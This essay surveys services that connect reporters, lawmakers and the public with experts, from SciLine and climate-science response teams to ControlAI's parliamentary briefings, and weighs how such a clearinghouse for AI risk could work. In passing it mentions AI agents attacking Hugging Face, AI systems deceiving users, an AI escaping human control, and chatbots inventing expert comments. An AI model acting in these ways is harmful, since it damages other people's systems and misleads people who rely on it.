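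The market also has to be safe, meaning that people can take part honestly without ending up worse off. Under Boston's old system for assigning school places, parents who ranked a popular school first and did not get it could lose their second choice as well, so cautious parents had a reason to hide which school they wanted most.

Taking part is unsafe for scientists if a reporter might misquote them or an employer might punish them. It is also unsafe for the people asking questions if the expert might be a fraud or a campaigner who hasn't disclosed it.

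A short calculation shows how thick a roster has to be. Suppose m people on it could answer a particular request, and each is free and willing with probability a. If their availability is independent, the chance that at least one can help is

P = 1 − (1 − a)^m

If each person is available one time in five, three suitable people give a 49% chance of filling a request, ten give 89%, and sixteen give 97%. A roster of 200 experts on AI risk, spread evenly over ten specialities, would have 20 people for each and could fill almost 99% of requests. A roster of 100 would have ten for each and could fill 89%. Real rosters are less even, so some specialities would fill a much smaller share of requests.

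Congestion depends on how the clearinghouse contacts these people. If it writes to one at a time and allows half an hour for each, it will need about five attempts on average, and the reporter will wait two and a half hours. Writing to all sixteen at once would probably get an answer sooner. But about three would offer to help when the reporter needs only one, and scientists who often prepare for interviews that do not happen may stop replying.

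### Two climate services in 2010

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society with more than 58,000 members, tried matching journalists with scientists on a large scale. It began with a ten-day pilot in December 2009, during the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, in which members answered reporters' questions by email around the clock. The pilot received 54 questions from 27 news outlets, including *Newsweek* and National Public Radio, according to the AGU's *Climate question & answer service ready for journalists' questions* (2010).

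The AGU then tried two designs. It announced the first, a small clearinghouse, in June 2010 in *Climate experts available to answer journalists' science questions*. More than 115 specialists from 14 countries had joined a database, and the society's press officers passed each question to a suitable specialist. Between them, the specialists spoke 18 languages besides English.

In November the AGU brought back the question service with about 700 volunteers, all with doctorates. Reporters wrote to a shared inbox, and teams of up to ten scientists took shifts on weekdays. UCAR's *Climate question-and-answer service available for journalists* (2010) names Jeffrey Taylor, a scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, as the manager. This design requires less searching for an expert because scientists are already on duty, but they may not include a specialist in the question's subject.

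The service seems to have had far more scientists than it needed, whereas Vaniver worried about thousands of askers and too few experts. The 2009 pilot received about five questions a day. At that rate, a full team of ten on an eight-hour shift provides 80 hours of cover, or about 15 hours for each question. By February 2011 the service had answered 68 media outlets, about one for every ten registered scientists (Palmer 2011, *Climate Science Rapid Response Team pairs scientists and media*).

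The Climate Science Rapid Response Team also opened in November 2010. Its founders were Scott Mandia, a professor of physical sciences at a community college in New York State, John Abraham, an engineer who specialises in heat transfer, and Ray Weymann, a retired astronomer. None of them was a climate scientist. They took turns reading the inbox, worked without pay and had no funding. Weymann told the journalist Jonathan Stray that their role was only to "direct traffic" to people who knew the subject, and that they did not answer questions or edit the answers.

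Stray tested ClimateRapidResponse.org by asking who ran it. Weymann replied within 20 minutes, and Stray published the reply in *ClimateRapidResponse.org aims to connect journalists to real climate scientists, on deadline*. The team had by then recruited about 70 scientists, choosing them for their original research in peer-reviewed journals. It did not give reporters the full list, because the service was meant to direct each inquiry to the scientists best able to answer it. Reporters learned the name and affiliation of whoever answered them, so they could check that person's qualifications.

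By February 2011 the roster had grown to 135 scientists. More than 100 media organisations and government officials had used the service, and two or three media requests came in on a typical day. Mandia told Palmer that most scientists got an inquiry once or twice a month, which roughly fits the volume of requests. The matchmakers wrote to up to three scientists about each request, so 75 requests a month would mean at most 225 messages, or fewer than two per scientist. With three people reading email, the service spread the work widely enough that it didn't have to rely on famous scientists or overwork anyone.

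Some reporters needed more than an answer to a question. Eli Kintisch of *Science* was live-blogging a House of Representatives hearing and wanted a scientist who knew the basics, had experience with the public and was free for two to four hours. He already had climate sources, but the matching service saved him from calling them one by one. His case suggests a weaker version of Vaniver's premise, that a well-connected reporter can find experts but can't quickly find one who is free.

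### The charge of advocacy

Shortly before the launch, the *Los Angeles Times* wrongly reported that the two services were connected, which gave the impression that scientists were organising to fight back against politicians. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives, where climate science was a partisan subject. Palmer reports that AGU staff hurried to correct the story because they feared people in Congress would consider their service too political.

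The AGU had tried to avoid this by accepting questions about science but not policy, and by letting any qualified scientist volunteer, whatever their opinions. The Rapid Response Team also denied being a lobbying group, but it invited its members individually. One of them, the atmospheric scientist Andrew Dessler, described the team as a way to respond to "the denial machine". A reporter who trusted Dessler on atmospheric physics might still want to know that he saw the work this way.

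The mistaken story was dangerous for the AGU because its members' work was partly publicly funded and the story could damage its reputation for neutrality. Scientists at government laboratories also had reason to be careful about joining anything that looked like a campaign. In Roth's terms, the newspaper article had made the AGU's service less safe to join.

The publicity helped the Rapid Response Team. Mandia said that scientists thought the criticism was unfair and wanted to get involved, and that membership quadrupled. The team had offered its scientists anonymity, but none asked for it. The growth gave the team more experts to match with journalists, but it may have made the membership less balanced, because people who join after a political attack are likely to have stronger feelings than those who do not. A clearinghouse for AI risk could expect a similar increase in volunteers if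 a technology executive accused it of spreading panic.

The AGU's rule against policy questions would be hard to apply to AI risk. Under it, a volunteer could explain whether researchers can read an AI system's intentions from its inner workings, but couldn't answer whether governments should halt AI development. Many questions mix science and policy. For example, anyone who asks "Should I be worried?" wants to know both what is likely and what to do about it. A strict rule would also exclude most questions lawmakers want to ask.

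The AGU planned to run its service as an extended pilot until at least the third week of January 2011, and it promised to collect data to evaluate it. It is unclear how long either service continued after that winter, so their early figures are weak evidence of whether volunteers will keep going for years. The Rapid Response Team looks especially fragile because it depended on three unpaid people, one of whom could expect the day's first request at 5:30 a.m.

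### SciLine's numbers

SciLine opened in October 2017 with a paid staff and money from several foundations. Its founding director was Rick Weiss, a former science reporter at the *Washington Post*. He wanted above all to help local and general reporters, who increasingly covered science because their newspapers had laid off the specialists.

The figures in this table are SciLine's own. The first row comes from a SciLine presentation and SciLine's first-year account, and the second from Weiss (2019), *Curating Scientific Expertise for Distribution on Deadline*. The third comes from the Department of Energy's summary of a talk by Weiss, *Scientific Expertise and Context on Deadline*, and the fourth from Cronkite News Lab.

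| Date | Requests in scope | Requests filled | Experts in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 309 | 300 (97.1%) | More than 7,500 |
| April 2019 | 476 | 464 (97.5%) | More than 10,000 |
| Undated, probably 2019 or early 2020 | At least 700 | 98% | Not given |
| Undated, during the COVID-19 pandemic | Not given | Close to 2,000 | 23,000 |

These success rates are high partly because they exclude requests that SciLine considered outside its scope. By October 2018 it had received 371 requests, about one in six of which were out of scope, and had filled 81% of the total. Excluding some requests may be reasonable, for instance if students were asking for help with homework. But an AI-risk clearinghouse could report 97% while turning away most of the people who write to it, so it should publish its success rate for all requests as well as for those in scope.

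SciLine's database of 7,500 experts was not always enough, because reporters asked for unusual combinations of knowledge. A reporter in Georgia was covering an application to look for oil under the sea by setting off blasts of air, and local people worried about unexploded bombs from the Second World War on the seabed there. SciLine found a marine scientist who knew the effects of oil exploration and a geophysicist who had studied sunken munitions near Hawaii. In its first-year account, SciLine wrote that it often had to search the web under time pressure and that the database would have to become considerably larger.

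AI risk is a narrower field than science as a whole, but questions about it can be just as specific. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a reporter might have wanted someone who understood both computer break-ins and how companies test AI systems. An expert who can explain why an AI might try to escape human control may not know how it could get through a firewall.

SciLine received 309 in-scope requests in its first year, only about six a week, and the rate stayed roughly the same until April 2019. Demand then surged during the pandemic, when, as associate director Becky Hazen put it, "every local reporter in America became a science reporter or a health reporter." This is good evidence for Vaniver's premise, at least for reporters who suddenly have to cover an unfamiliar subject. Hazen said such reporters do not know whom to call. Jim Morelli, a Boston television reporter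 with a degree in pharmacy, knew whom to call but found it very hard to get doctors to call back. He began using SciLine at least once a week.

The roughly 2,000 requests came from about 650 journalists, an average of three each. Most American journalists have therefore never used the service, including many who would presumably benefit. A clearinghouse has to reach people with questions as well as recruit experts. The AGU recruited 700 volunteers but was less successful at reaching people with questions for them.

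SciLine found local television stations the hardest to help because they wanted experts who could appear on camera that day. So it began inviting scientists to speak about a topic in the news and let reporters book 15-minute slots with them. It also sent the scientists lights. A scientist who sets aside two hours can give eight stations their own interviews without anyone arranging eight separate appointments. The same method would suit AI news, where many reporters want to ask about the same event in the same week.

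Kennedy (2025) reports in *Matt DeRienzo tells us how SciLine is connecting scientists with journalists* that SciLine had a staff of 14 under a new director, up from five in 2018. A SciLine job advertisement from March 2026 suggests that it was still operating then. It had also begun to collect experts' quotes on breaking news and distribute them to reporters. Its published counts don't separate requests about AI from other requests, so they don't show how often reporters ask about AI, let alone about extinction.

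Safety has become more of a problem for SciLine's scientists. In August 2025, SciLine's *When Scientist Sources Are Reluctant To Speak With Reporters* advised reporters on what to do when a scientist declines an interview. Many American scientists were facing cuts to their research funding and tighter press rules at their institutions. Weiss had earlier told Department of Energy staff that researchers at the department's laboratories could speak freely about their own research, but should not speak for their laboratory on policy, budgets or national security without permission.

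Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that build it, and a company can restrict what its employees say much more than a university usually can. A clearinghouse can ask these experts in advance which subjects they are free to discuss, so that reporters don't spend hours waiting for a press office to refuse a request.

### Better coverage

When SciLine fills a request, it gives a reporter the name of a suitable scientist before the deadline. The reporter may still not call, or may misunderstand the answer. Weiss said that 80% of the resulting stories quoted a SciLine expert, and that in the others the scientist helped shape the story. But an article can include a good quote and still be bad overall, and the reporter might have found an equally good scientist without SciLine.

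If all 464 requests that SciLine had filled by April 2019 led to stories, and 80% of those stories quoted its experts, then its experts appeared in about 371. SciLine improved the sourcing of about 186 of these if half the reporters would otherwise have found someone just as good, and about 37 if nine in ten would have. Nobody knows the real share. In its account of its first year, SciLine said it had no way to measure its ultimate success, meaning whether readers had come to see that evidence differs from opinion.

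A researcher could test whether a matching service improves reporters' articles. When the service has more requests than it can handle, it could choose at random which to accept, and specialists could then rate the finished articles without knowing which reporters had received help. The published evidence on SciLine comes from asking its users instead.

*The State of Science Reporting in Today's Digital Media Landscape* (2024) reports a survey of journalists and scientists who had used SciLine's matching service at least once. Dudo, Anderson and Bunshee, who work with the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin, produced the report in partnership with SciLine. Journalists overwhelmingly called the service helpful, fast and accessible. Both groups trusted it and described their recent conversations with each other as mostly respectful and pleasant. Half the scientists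 said they were more likely to accept an interview if SciLine had sent the journalist.

That last result is the most useful for Vaniver's argument because it suggests that an intermediary can prompt scientists to give new answers as well as find existing ones. A scientist who ignores an email from a stranger may agree to answer the same question if someone they trust has vetted the sender. Only half the scientists regularly vetted journalists themselves. The comparable finding for journalists is less clear. Dudo and colleagues write that journalists are "83% more likely" to contact a scientist they found through SciLine, which may mean that 83% of them said they were more likely to do so.

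The survey could not include people who had never heard of SciLine, and people who had a bad experience may have been less willing to answer. It also measured satisfaction, and a reporter can be very satisfied with a quick, friendly scientist whose answers are wrong. Both groups ranked listening to other people's views on scientific issues among the least important aims of science communication. This supports Scheufele and colleagues' worry that such services carry answers only in one direction.

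SciLine found that one of the most valuable things its experts did was to talk reporters out of covering discoveries that seemed exciting but added little or were doubtful. Counting quotes doesn't measure this benefit. An expert on AI could similarly talk a reporter out of covering a company's unsupported claim about its newest model, or a frightening anecdote about a chatbot that turns out to have followed its instructions.

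### One comment for many reporters

A science media centre saves experts time by asking for a comment once and sending it to many reporters. When a big story breaks or a journal is about to publish a striking paper, staff write to suitable experts, collect a few paragraphs from each and email them to journalists. The first such centre opened in London in 2002, after British scientists had fared badly in public arguments over genetically modified food and vaccines. Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Spain and other countries later set up their own.

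If 20 reporters each want a 20-minute conversation, the expert spends almost seven hours on the telephone. If a written comment takes 40 minutes and satisfies all of them, the expert saves six hours. With N reporters, t minutes for each call and w minutes for the comment, the saving is

S = N × t − w

An expert therefore saves time if the comment replaces more than w/t calls, which is two in this example. An expert who doesn't have time for 20 calls can still reach 20 newsrooms with one comment.

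An expert's comment for one science media centre can also reach reporters in other countries. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers of the papers. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in a comment for the Science Media Centre New Zealand that the conference was acceptable as an experiment, but he worried that journalists or the public would mistake it for an ordinary research meeting. The Science Media Centre Spain published the same comment for its own reporters. The Australian centre collected other experts' views on the event on Scimex, a science news website, and told reporters they could use them.

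Knott's single comment could therefore appear in newspapers on opposite sides of the world. A reader who sees it in three of them may think that three reporters independently sought him out, although all three articles rely on the same opinion. The reporters also lose the chance to ask him what he means. This matters little for his comment on the conference, which is short and clear. It matters more for an estimate of extinction risk, where a follow-up question could establish whether the expert means that everyone dies or that people lose control.

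In *Science media: Centre of attention* (2013), the *Nature* reporter Ewen Callaway wrote that some people thought Fiona Fox, director of the Science Media Centre in London, was saving science journalism, while others thought she was destroying it. Supporters say the centre gets accurate information to reporters while they still have time to use it. Critics say it promotes the interests of scientists and makes reporters passive, because they can fill an article from an email. The centre takes money from companies and research institutions, but it limits how much most funders can give so that none can control it.

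For *Selling Science?* (2013), Andy Williams and Svenja Gajevic studied British newspaper coverage of a dispute over embryo research and interviewed journalists and their sources. Scientists wanted permission to create embryos that combined human genetic material with animal eggs, and some politicians and churches wanted to ban the practice. Williams and Gajevic concluded that supporters of the research, with the Science Media Centre in a leading role, had been very successful at influencing the news. It is hard to tell how much the centre contributed, since the scientists may also have had the better arguments. But the dispute was partly ethical, and the scientists were only one of several sides on the ethical question.

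The same could happen with AI risk if a centre asked only computer scientists whether governments should slow AI down. One way to avoid this is to choose a legal scholar for that question, as the New Zealand centre did in September 2026.

Users' opinions are again easier to collect than evidence of effects on the news. For its fifth evaluation, the Science Media Centre New Zealand (2025) invited 1,027 media professionals and 1,994 researchers who had dealt with it to complete a survey. Only 128 of the media professionals (12%) and 316 of the researchers (16%) did so. Fewer journalists took part than in the previous survey, which the centre linked to consolidation in the news media. The centre's keenest users were probably the most likely to reply, so the responses may not represent everyone it serves.

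The London Science Media Centre now regularly covers AI. Its list of reactions has 20 entries, from the British government's AI plan of January 2025 to autumn 2026. Twelve are about medicine or biology, such as software that looks for prostate cancer. Four are about AI companies' models. They cover the release of ChatGPT-5 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and more recently OpenAI's decision to halt a new model over safety concerns and the attack on Hugging Face. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, was among those who commented on the attack.

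Reporters could therefore get a scientist's view of the two most alarming of these events without calling Hinton or Bengio. But the centre responds to news and new studies, so it is less helpful to a reporter who wants to explain the general argument about AI risk in a week with little news.

Science Feedback, an organisation that checks scientific claims in the media, combines the two approaches. According to its *Introducing the Climate Science Desk*, a fact-checker can submit a claim, article, video or question. An editor finds the right people among about 400 climate scientists, as a clearinghouse would, and then publishes their answers under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The fact-checker gets a personal answer, which others with the same question may later find. People often ask about AI risk in nearly the same words, so this approach could save a great deal of time there.

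When a question is about reporting rather than science, other reporters may be the right people to ask. In July 2026, The Open Notebook's *Local Science Reporting Help Desk* offered reporters on deadline quick answers from a community of local reporters and editors. Someone writing about AI for the first time may first need advice on which claims to check, and need a scientist only later.

### Open calls and invented experts

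In 2008 the American publicist Peter Shankman started Help a Reporter Out, or HARO, which became the best-known open call. Reporters submitted requests, and HARO emailed them in long lists to thousands of people who wanted to appear in the news. It was free for reporters, and it had so many recipients that even a very specific request, such as one for a beekeeper with a law degree, had some chance of reaching the right person.

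The public relations company Cision later owned HARO, moved it to a platform called Connectively, and closed the platform in December 2024. Featured, another company that connects experts with publishers, bought HARO and revived the emails in April 2025. Shankman had meanwhile started a similar list called Source of Sources. HARO's quick replacement suggests that reporters and publicists still wanted the service, despite its problems.

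By 2025 chatbots could write a plausible expert comment in seconds. That year *Press Gazette*, a British trade publication for journalists, investigated experts who may not have existed. One was a psychologist, supposedly educated at Oxford, whom British newspapers and magazines had quoted on many subjects. The publication found no good evidence that she was real, and several outlets removed her comments. It also reported on publicists who used AI to answer journalists' requests in bulk. Companies have a financial motive to do this because a link from a newspaper can move their website up in search results.

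Fake replies cause congestion even if the reporter recognises every one of them in the end. Suppose a reporter checks replies in random order until one turns out to be from a genuine expert. If K of the N replies are genuine, the average number of checks is

E = (N + 1)/(K + 1)

If ten replies are genuine and ten are fake, a reporter needs about two checks on average to find a real expert. With 90 fake replies and the same ten genuine ones, the average rises to just over nine checks, or about an hour and a half at ten minutes each. Some reporters will give up checking and use the reply that reads best, which a chatbot may well have written.

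ResponseSource runs one of these services. Its *How the Journalist Enquiry Service is evolving to better connect the media* warns that requests on social media attract spam and unverified advice, and says the company sends reporters' requests only to communications professionals it has vetted. The piece also advertises the service. Vetting a publicist does not establish that the publicist's client is an expert, or even that the client exists, so the reporter still has to check.

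Interview Click (2026), from the company behind the 1984 directory, publishes questions and answers that anyone can search. Other experts can then spot false answers if they look. But a reporter with an exclusive story will not want competitors to read the question, and people who want publicity can get it by answering publicly.

An open call for experts on AI risk would be unusually easy to abuse. The field has no licence that reporters can look up, many real experts are independent, and a chatbot can imitate their writing. A company selling AI software could supply a "safety researcher" who recommends its product. SciLine avoids most of this by approaching scientists itself, since people who did not seek publicity have less reason to invent a career. It also speaks with each scientist before the reporter does. A volunteer clearinghouse could at least hold a video call with each new expert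 and contact their employer or a colleague.

### Requests from the public

SciLine and the AGU's service accept questions from journalists, and the Rapid Response Team also accepted them from government officials. None of the three was open to members of the public such as Snoop Dogg. They had a good reason, because an hour spent on a reporter may inform thousands of readers. But their success is little evidence that a similar service would work for the public, who would make up most of Vaniver's ten thousand.

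SciLine's method would be too expensive for them. If its five staff members each worked 1,800 hours in the first year, they had 9,000 hours in total, or 30 for each of the 300 requests they filled. The real figure must be lower, since they also built the database, wrote fact sheets and visited newsrooms. But even at one hour of staff time per request, ten thousand requests would require five or six full-time employees for a year, not counting the experts' time.

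The AGU's shift system would take less work than matching each person with an expert, because whoever is on duty answers. If ten thousand people a year each want half an hour, they need 5,000 hours of conversation. Four volunteers on duty for eight hours a day, five days a week and 48 weeks a year would provide 7,680 hours and be busy 65% of the time. Shared among 200 volunteers, that is about 38 hours each per year. By the queueing formula, people would rarely wait long unless many called at once, as they might after a frightening news report.

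This could work only with generalists, since nobody can choose the caller's question in advance. A generalist is good enough for the nurse who asks whether AI could kill everyone. Volunteers would also take on risks that SciLine's scientists mostly avoid. A journalist has an employer and published articles that someone can check before the interview, but a member of the public may be anonymous, abusive or in serious distress. Someone on duty would need to know when to end a call and when to give the caller the number of a crisis line.

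## How journalists and the public reach AI-risk experts

No organisation seems to do for AI risk what SciLine does for science in general. A reporter who needs an expert can write to a research group's press office, look through a university's list of experts or call someone they already know. Members of the public can talk to volunteers, though most of the available calls are for people who want to work on AI safety. Some lawmakers receive unsolicited briefings, and employees of AI companies have had their own confidential service.

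### Three ways to find a source

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter that warned of serious risks from AI and asked the companies for more transparency and better whistleblower protection. A business reporter who had to write about the letter by the next evening might want someone outside the companies to say whether the warning was reasonable.

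She could have tried the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier. The center's *Press & Media* page had one email address, some logos to download and no promise of how soon anyone would reply. A press officer there can do much of what SciLine's staff do, such as picking a colleague who knows the subject and checking that they are free, but will normally offer one of the center's own experts. An organisation that exists to reduce AI risk was unlikely to send her someone who thought the employees were exaggerating, so she would have needed a second source for that view.

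The center has put more effort into publicity since then. It hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist, to turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation" (*John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*). In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, formerly head of communications at the trading company Robinhood, to oversee its media relations. She is also responsible for "narrative strategy", so her staff promote a message as well as helping reporters.

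Universities also offer experts to journalists. The day after the employees signed their letter, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024) named nine academics who could comment on it. Three study misinformation, two study election campaigns and one studies voting rights. The others work on technology law, AI governance and how businesses manage the risks of AI. Any of these three could have told a reporter something useful about regulation, but none of the nine was listed as an expert on whistleblowing or on losing control of AI. The university also wrote that the nine could explain what to expect in the Senate, which had little to do with the letter, so its press office may have reused an older list.

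Commercial lists can include experts whose work is even further from AI risk. ResponseSource's AI experts include Martin Taylor, deputy chief executive of the technology company Content Guru. His background is in cloud communications and billing, so he could probably answer questions about how a call centre uses AI, but perhaps not about AI risk.

A technology reporter who already knew one of the letter's signers could have called them that evening. This is probably the quickest route, and the reporter already knows whether the person explains things well. But it doesn't help people without such contacts, like the business reporter, who need help most. It is also one reason the same few names keep appearing in the news.

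Judging by its name, the AI Safety Communications Centre seems to match reporters with experts. But it does not seem to have published how many journalists used it, how quickly it answered them or whether it is still open. General services have met part of the need. For example, the New Zealand centre collected experts' reactions to the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the Science Media Centre's *Frontier AI* page.

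There may have been too little demand for a separate AI-risk service. SciLine received 309 requests within its scope in its first year. If one in fifty had been about AI risk, there would have been about six that year, and even one in five would have meant only slightly more than one a week. Demand is presumably higher after the incidents of summer 2026, but a new service might still do better as a specialist desk inside an existing one.

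### What a source agrees to

Before an interview, the expert and the reporter should agree on how the reporter may use what the expert says. *On the record* means the reporter can quote the expert by name. *On background* usually means the reporter can use the information, and often quote it, but can identify the expert only by an agreed description, such as "a former OpenAI employee". If the conversation is *off the record*, the reporter cannot publish what the expert said, although many reporters will try to confirm it elsewhere.

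Journalists differ in how they use these terms, particularly "on background", so it is safer for an expert to ask what the reporter means by them. The expert also has to agree on the terms with the reporter before speaking. If a researcher declares an interview off the record only after it ends, there is no agreement, and the reporter may quote all of it.

Most academics can explain AI risk on the record, so readers can look them up. An employee who describes what happens inside a company may lose their job if named. If the reporter withholds the name, readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the source is and what they know.

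### Why experts hold back

*Why Talk to Journalists*, a 2025 post by an AI journalist, argues that people who work on AI safety should give more interviews. Its main reason is that most of their plans depend on action by companies, politicians or the public, and the news reaches all of them. For example, stories about users who became psychotic after long conversations with GPT-4o reached OpenAI's investors and employees as well as its customers. The journalist also argues that if safety researchers refuse to talk, reporters will rely on company publicists and on people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

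The post also claims that a single quote can connect a story to the larger danger. Its example is a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee called the race between AI companies "incredibly intense". The example shows that adding something to a story can take little effort, but the quote is about competition, so a reader who had never heard of extinction risk would not have learned about it there.

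Many experts are afraid that a reporter will misquote them. The journalist replies that this happens less often than they expect, that experienced reporters make fewer mistakes, and that an interview can be worth giving even if it goes wrong. This last point is easier to assess as a formula. An interview is worth giving if

(1 − q)B > qH + C

Here q is the chance that the reporter badly misrepresents the expert, H is the harm if that happens, B is the benefit of the interview if it does not, and C is the value of the expert's time. If q is 1/10 and C is zero, the expert should agree to the interview unless the harm is at least nine times the benefit.

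One reader of the post objected that the one statement in ten that comes out wrong might be the most important one. The journalist thought this unlikely, because reporters fear being caught in an error and make most of their mistakes in details that get little scrutiny, such as a rushed explanation of how a language model works. Bengio's experience is a counterexample, because the BBC put the word he disputed, "lost", in a headline. Another reader suggested that sources record the interview themselves and get permission to publish the recording. People could then check what the expert had said, although this would not prevent a bad headline.

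Employers' rules are harder to get around. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. Until 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The post advises employees who might become whistleblowers to practise on less important stories first, so that they already know a journalist when it matters. That is good advice for employees whose companies allow it, but others could lose their jobs for practising.

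Interviews also take time, which is a better reason to refuse for a leading expert than for a good-enough expert who gets one request a month. The post includes no estimate of how long an interview takes, and its writer is a journalist, who benefits when sources agree to talk.

Some people dislike the idea of steering the news. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the journalist's post cynical because it lists status, gossip and harming competitors among the motives for talking to reporters, and said that most people are kinder than that. The journalist accepted that some sources want to help the public. Reporters will trust a clearinghouse's answers less if they think its experts are trying to steer them.

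### Training the reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism teaches journalists enough about AI to ask better questions. It runs a twelve-month fellowship with ten weeks of training, a week of meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area and nine months at a newsroom. Earlier fellows have worked at *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Stipends are $60,000 to $80,000 for people early in their careers, and $90,000 to $110,000 for those with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI (Roush 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*).

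Expert speakers take part in the programme, so fellows should finish it with knowledge and people to call, both of which the business reporter lacked. But the training is expensive compared with an introduction. If a fellow on $70,000 writes two stories a week during the nine months, the stipend comes to about $900 per story, though that cost falls if the fellow keeps covering AI for years afterwards. Even fifty fellows a year would be a small share of the reporters who now occasionally write about AI, and a reporter at a small local paper can rarely leave for a year.

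Tarbell also gives experienced journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects, according to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026). It is particularly interested in reporting that holds the leading AI companies accountable.

Tarbell's independence is open to question because some of its money has come from philanthropists who also fund AI safety work, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A company that gets bad press from a fellow can complain that its critics paid for the story. Editors at the host newsroom supervise the fellows and decide what to publish, so a funder cannot easily make Bloomberg print something. But funders can influence the news by paying for more reporting on one subject than on others. Newsrooms could help by telling readers when a fellow wrote a story. Someone could also compare fellows' articles with those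 of colleagues covering the same events, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Volunteers for the public

AI Safety Quest, the best-known group whose volunteers talk to strangers about AI risk, has offered free video calls to newcomers. *Volunteer projects*, a list on AISafety.com, describes the group's purpose as helping people find their way around the field, meet like-minded people and choose projects that fit their skills. This would suit the master's student who asked in the May 2023 thread whether to take a course in reinforcement learning, but the nurse who wants to know whether AI could kill everyone does not want to join a project. The group was still active in spring 2026, when it was looking for a webmaster, but it does not seem to publish how many volunteers it has or how many people they talk to.

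Such help can be fragile. AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, gave newcomers someone friendly to talk to, and also ran a newsletter, an online discussion group and free health coaching. Around 2023, its head, JJ Hepburn, announced that it was paused indefinitely. Hepburn was burnt out, and the charity had run out of money while waiting for a decision on its application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for many small AI safety projects.

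Hepburn learned a few days after the announcement that the fund had delayed because it was short of money itself. Someone who could have paid for a year of the service had held back, assuming the delay meant that the fund had doubts about the charity. This misunderstanding helped to close the service. By then, more money would not have been enough to keep it open, because Hepburn no longer wanted to run it. People who had used the service thanked Hepburn warmly, and one hoped that AI Safety Quest would take over some of its work.

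In December 2023, Arkose began offering one-on-one calls to experienced machine-learning professionals who were considering safety research. It later announced that it was closing, and one person who replied to the announcement knew of no other organisation doing the same work. Both AI Safety Support and Arkose helped people who might later work in the field, so funders could hope that their money would produce researchers. A service for members of the public, such as worried nurses, would find it harder to show donors what their money had achieved.

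Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, has a Discord server (a kind of online chat room) where people discuss the subject. The server is cheap to run because anyone there can reply, and a good answer may come within minutes. But a newcomer cannot easily tell whether the person replying is a researcher or another newcomer, and it is unclear how many questions get a good answer.

Local groups try to reach people who would never join such a server. *Get Involved*, a guide for volunteers in American cities, argues that most communities have no visible, approachable place where people can ask about AI risk. It suggests seven kinds of outreach, from talking to a friend to running a half-day booth at an event. The guide tells volunteers not to debate, endorse candidates or improvise statistics, and it doesn't require them to believe in extinction risk.

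The ban on improvised statistics should prevent mistakes like the one Scher made on television. But a volunteer who follows the rules can answer a good objection with little more than a link to a short overview. In the guide, volunteers are asked to record people's questions to improve later messages. A local group that also passed the hard questions to an expert and sent back the answers would resemble the front line of Garicano's model.

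Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, an American campaign, in January 2026, and Jon Warnow has led it since August. It is looking for volunteers among students, parents and people in smaller cities and rural areas. If the findings about women in Decatur apply here, a parent from the same school may be easier to believe than a researcher from Berkeley. But the group aims to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, so its volunteers will be recruiting supporters as well as explaining the risks.

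People who work on AI safety have become more interested in reaching the public. BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* reached the conclusion in its title after about 30 interviews, mostly in the United Kingdom. An expert on call does a different job from an advocate, because the expert has to start from what the caller wants to know rather than decide what people should hear.

### Briefings for lawmakers

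ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, goes to lawmakers instead of waiting for their questions. Leticia García Martínez, who heads its work with British parliamentarians, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, or about two a week, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only staff attended the rest. About two in five were with members of the House of Commons, and most of the others with the House of Lords.

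The AGU had 700 volunteers and too few reporters asking questions. ControlAI avoided that problem by writing to lawmakers without waiting for them to ask, although it had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Parliamentarians have teams of perhaps two to five people and little time to read research. García Martínez says many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. She trained as an economist, but she easily meets the good-enough standard on such points.

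She also advises people who brief lawmakers to admit when a question is outside their expertise and to say how certain they are. Both are good rules for anyone on a roster. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began bringing up practical steps earlier.

The steps she suggests are ControlAI's own. The organisation asks lawmakers to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and it has increasingly argued for a ban on superintelligence because it believes nobody can develop it safely. LeCun would dispute that, so a lawmaker who wants to know what experts believe should also hear from someone else. British MPs can ask the House of Commons Library, whose researchers work for members of every party.

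lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and that about three members of staff did this work. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% then did. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. They say so openly.

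This is an impressive result for a campaign, but it does not measure how well ControlAI informs people. A lawmaker could sign because they already wanted more regulation, or understand the briefing and refuse. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably already more interested than their colleagues, so it is hard to know how much the conversations themselves mattered. They do seem to work much better than emails. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than ten thousand emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails.

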